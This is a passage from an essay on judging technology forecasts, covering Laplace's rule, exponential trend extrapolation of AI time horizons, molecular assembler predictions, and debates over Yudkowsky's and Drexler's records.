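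Some evidence supports this crude method. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, the astrophysicist Richard Gott used a closely related method to predict that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he gave 95% ranges for the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their ranges. But Ord points out that the method can be well calibrated and still useless. If you guess that everyone will live as many more years as they have already lived, you will be too high about as often as too low, but your guess for a ninety-year-old will be ninety more years, which is far too high.

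Laplace's rule also does badly early on. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns against relying on it when little time has passed and there is reason to expect a long wait. Two years into a project to build an assembler, the rule would have given a 25% chance of success in the third year.

Tom Davidson worked out a more cautious version for artificial general intelligence (AGI). As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, he treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%. In one example from Davidson (2021), *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forecaster starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. By 2020, decades of failure have raised the probability of impossibility to 92%. With a first-year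 chance of 1% instead, it would still be under a third. The probability reached 92% because Laplace's rule set the early chances of success too high, not because the arguments for impossibility had improved. Few people who have used the AI of 2026 would put 92% on AGI being impossible.

The choice matters just as much for assemblers. If each year since 1986 counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2.4% chance of success in the next year and a median date around 2067. Assuming a 1% chance in the first year instead lowers the next-year chance to 0.7% and moves the median date to around 2165. If Drexler's supporters are right that nobody seriously tried, most of those forty years weren't trials, so they are weak evidence of how hard assemblers are to build.

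### Why the date should not drift on average

Even if a rational forecaster's date moves later after every uneventful year, the first date wasn't necessarily too early, because some years are eventful.

Take the 2.3% hazard again. The mean wait is 1/0.023, or about 43.5 years, which is longer than the median because a few waits are very long. A year from now, there is a 97.7% chance that nothing has happened and the mean date has moved one year later. There is a 2.3% chance that the event has happened, about 42.5 years before the mean date. The two possibilities cancel:

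**0.977 × 1 year later = 0.023 × 42.5 years earlier**

To keep their probabilities coherent, a forecaster who expects their mean date to be later next year, averaging over everything that could happen, should move it now. The same rule applies to the probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed year, such as 2050. It doesn't hold exactly for the median, so a median that slips later is weaker evidence of a faulty forecast.

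It therefore takes many milestones to tell whether receding dates reflect bias. Suppose forecasters give each of a hundred independent milestones a 2.3% chance of arriving each year. About half should arrive within thirty years, and if only ten do, the forecasters were too optimistic. The count has to include the milestones that arrived, because the date will have receded for every one that hasn't.

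### How much a wrong threshold matters

In a forecast from a trend, the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even a large error in the threshold may move the date only a little. If the true threshold is ten times the assumed one, the quantity needs log₂(10), or 3.3, more doublings. How long they take depends on the doubling time. The first one below is the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported for AI time horizons in November 2026, and the second is close to Moore's law:

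| True threshold is higher by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 2 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 years | 20 years |

Someone who doesn't know whether a milestone needs a time horizon of a week or a year can still give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as the fast doubling continues. For a quantity that doubles every two years, the same uncertainty would spread the dates over more than a decade.

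METR made a similar point in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons. The paper estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one month, counted as 167 working hours. From one model's horizon of 39 minutes, with a doubling time of 218 days, reaching it would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the model's true horizon were half the measured one, the date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

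But as the threshold gets closer, an error in the threshold starts to matter more than an error in the doubling time. From the 27 hours reported in November 2026, one month is 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take about nine and a half months, which gives a date around September 2027, whereas Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was late 2029. A doubling time twice as long would now delay the September 2027 date by nine and a half months, and a threshold set ten times too low would delay it by a year.

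It is also the harder number to check. When Kwa and colleagues gave real bug fixes from their own software to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If task lengths are based on contractors' times, a forecast of when AI will match the maintainers has to allow for that factor, which adds 8 to 15 months at the present pace. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the tasks it completes 99% of the time are about one sixty-ninth as long as those it completes half the time, so requiring 99% reliability would add six doublings, or almost two years.

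### When the formula gives no date

All of this assumes that the milestone arrives once the measured quantity is high enough. Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, the model never has to cooperate or compete with others, a single mistake rarely ruins the task, and the environment mostly stays the same while the model works. They found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, which suggests that messiness delays the milestone but isn't a separate obstacle to it. However, this comparison covered only the range of messiness in their own tasks.

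If the milestone needs something that the trend doesn't measure, it arrives when the last requirement is met, and extrapolating the trend dates only one of them. Suppose a trend is certain to reach its threshold in 2030, but the milestone also needs an invention with a hazard of 5% a year from the end of 2026. The median date for the invention, and therefore for the milestone, is 2040. Doubling the speed of the trend would not change that median. If nobody knows the hazard of the invention, or even what the invention is, the formula can't be used to date the milestone.

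Molecular assemblers were in this position, because repeatedly halving the width of a printed line would never have produced a machine that makes specified chemical bonds.

Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection about AI in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that a higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but you can't tell from the score how much better. A small increase in the score could reflect a large increase in what the model can do, or the reverse. If he is right, "ten times the threshold" has no fixed meaning outside the benchmark. Forecasters could still extrapolate the score, and a threshold on it may still exist, but they couldn't find that threshold by reasoning that a milestone looks about ten times as hard as what models do today.

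### When one miss counts against another forecast

A missed date should change our confidence in another forecast only if both forecasts share the cause of the miss. That cause might be an author who is always too confident, a method that doesn't work, or a kind of milestone that is hard to date.

Suppose a forecasting method has an even chance of being good or bad, and that a good method's forecasts come true 70% of the time and a bad one's 20%. One miss lowers the chance that the method is good to 27%, and four independent misses lower it to 2%. All five of the years named in *Wired* have now passed without an assembler, but the forecasts were for the same machine, so counting them as independent misses would lower the chance far too much.

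Readers can also easily blame a missed date on the wrong method. In a 1999 essay quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He also recalled a graph of the smallest pieces of matter that people could manipulate, on which the line reached the scale of atoms around 2035. He set the graph aside because researchers had already moved single atoms, which he took as a sign that nanotechnology was very close. His miss therefore counts against the judgement he used to overrule the trend. The trend's own date is still nine years away, though for the reasons above the graph may have tracked the wrong thing.

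### Yudkowsky's record and what to infer from it

Ben Garfinkel wrote that post in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel takes the danger seriously, but he put the risk for this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

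Garfinkel's evidence was a series of earlier predictions by Yudkowsky, starting with nanotechnology by 2010. In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast that his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a typical scenario in which a few programmers in a basement find a deep insight and, with little computing power, write an AI that can rewrite itself. AI has since taken huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had held a dramatic view with too much confidence each time.

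Defenders replied that the first two predictions were over twenty years old, that Yudkowsky had disowned his writing from that period, and that the 2001 text called its date "only a guess". One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people in their early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. The old prediction also closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. This is Garfinkel's best argument, because a missed date counts against a later forecast when the same person makes the same kind of claim.

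The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach. Most people have no embarrassing record because they never made a large claim, he wrote, and for anyone breaking new ground, a mixed record is "the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for it and then still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Ngo offered some illustrative numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and Ngo is 10% sure. Halve Yudkowsky's figure, give it 30% of the weight, and the result is

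**0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2**

That only doubles the project's estimated value, and Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely changes a grant decision in such an uncertain field. Another commenter answered that the gaps are often far larger. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in half of all futures if the chance that AI kills everyone is 50%, but in only one in 10,000 if that chance is 99.99%. Halving the probabilities doesn't handle this well either, because it turns 99.99% and 90% into nearly the same number.

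Garfinkel's reply to Ngo was that being an unusually original thinker and having unusually reliable probabilities are different things.

Ngo's advice suits someone looking for ideas to work on, and Garfinkel's suits someone who needs a numerical estimate.

The weak point in Garfinkel's case is how he chose the examples. He called them cherry-picked in the post, and later conceded that he had used the first ones that came to mind and that the post did too little to support its main claim. Cherry-picking can make failed predictions much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Compare a calibrated forecaster, whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time, with an overconfident one, whose 90% claims come true half the time. If you pick two claims at random and both fail, the odds shift towards overconfidence by a factor of (0.5 / 0.1)², or 25. But if a critic searches twenty claims and presents two failures,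 the factor is only 1.6, because a calibrated forecaster would have at least two failures in twenty 61% of the time, and an overconfident one almost always would.

Garfinkel's examples fall somewhere between these cases. He was looking for failures, but among the beliefs that had guided Yudkowsky's work, and a person has fewer than twenty such beliefs. The examples are a reason to trust Yudkowsky's stated confidence somewhat less, but they are hardly any evidence about a trend that other people measured.

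### Should Drexler's misses discount his later views?

A similar argument arose more recently, when an admirer recommended Drexler's new writing on AI. A critic asked why anyone should care what Drexler predicts now, and pointed to the estimates that he and six others had given the Extropians' journal in 1995. By the critic's account, Drexler was the least accurate of the seven, having predicted that by 2026 there would be full molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

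One reader answered that *Engines of Creation* had also predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, which hardly anyone else expected in 1986, and that Drexler had almost entirely stopped giving dates. The reader thought people should read him to find out what is possible. The admirer added that he wasn't asking anyone to defer to Drexler, only to read him and judge the arguments. He also said that if everything on the 1995 list happened in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been off by a factor of two, which the admirer would count as mostly a win.

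The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of them did. He also said that recommending one person's views out of hundreds itself gives those views weight, and that Drexler's arguments about the shape of the future had been very persuasive and badly wrong.

The factor-of-two defence is weak. Even if the chance of building an assembler were 1% a year, there would be a 26% chance of one in the next thirty years, so almost any forecast of something possible can look as if it might still come true. Someone who had planned their career around the original date would not consider a late arrival a success.

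The reader's distinction between dates and possibilities is better. Drexler's misses are strong evidence against his dates, though his recent work on AI contains few dates. They are weaker evidence against his reasoning about what machines could do, most of which nobody has tested. But the assembler has not become central to anything in forty years, and that counts against a step he may still be taking, from showing that a technology is possible to concluding that the future will be built around it.

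### The case for tempering trend forecasts

A trend that is about to flatten can still look exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, showed this with METR's own data. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that it had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025, so progress might soon level off. They suggested that a model's ability may be the product of its basic training and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. Reasoning can then drive growth as gains from basic training slow, and overall ability looks exponential until no new component is left to sustain it. They argued that the data could not rule out a plateau, but did not predict one.

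Their simple S-curve soon failed. Such a curve is steepest at half its final height, so to level off at 27 hours it would have had to pass 13.5 hours in June 2025. The best model in March 2025 managed about 50 minutes. Part of the problem was fitting the curve to the raw time horizons, which makes its shape depend mostly on the few largest values. But this doesn't refute the general argument. Their two-part model put the steepest point for reasoning in June 2026, and one failed prediction of a plateau doesn't show that there will never be one.

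The better reason for tempering a trend forecast is that leaving out a requirement can only make the date too early. If a milestone needs four things, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready by the trend's date, the chance that all four are ready is about 6%. A forecaster who accounts for only one of them will be too optimistic, however accurately they measure it.

### The case against

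The opposite mistake is to overlook alternatives. If a milestone can be reached by three independent routes, each with an even chance of working by some date, the chance that at least one works is 88%. Chipmakers had another route when EUV was late. Critics of a trend rarely allow for routes they haven't thought of.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects premature predictions that a trend would level off. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made much the same mistake with solar power. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues first. He argues that every exponential ends, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. Cotra set her median for the end of 2026 above the long-run trend, which pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, yet METR's figure in November was even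 higher than her median.

Alexander assumes by default that a process nobody understands will continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which gives it another seven years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, and in METR's data, it seems to have sped up around the start of 2024. That makes the trend three years old, with a 40% chance (1 − 3/5) of changing within two years. The change could be a further acceleration rather than a slowdown. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone builds one, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

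New measurements can also quickly outweigh a bad history. Suppose the record of failed predictions leaves you 20% confident that a trend will continue. You then get two years of data that had a 50% chance of occurring if the trend was going to continue and a 2% chance if it was about to stall. Your confidence should rise to 86%. A forecast of the first molecular assembler couldn't be tested this way, because there was nothing to measure along the way. But the two years of data would be just as likely whether the threshold was right or ten times too low, so they shouldn't change your doubts about the threshold.
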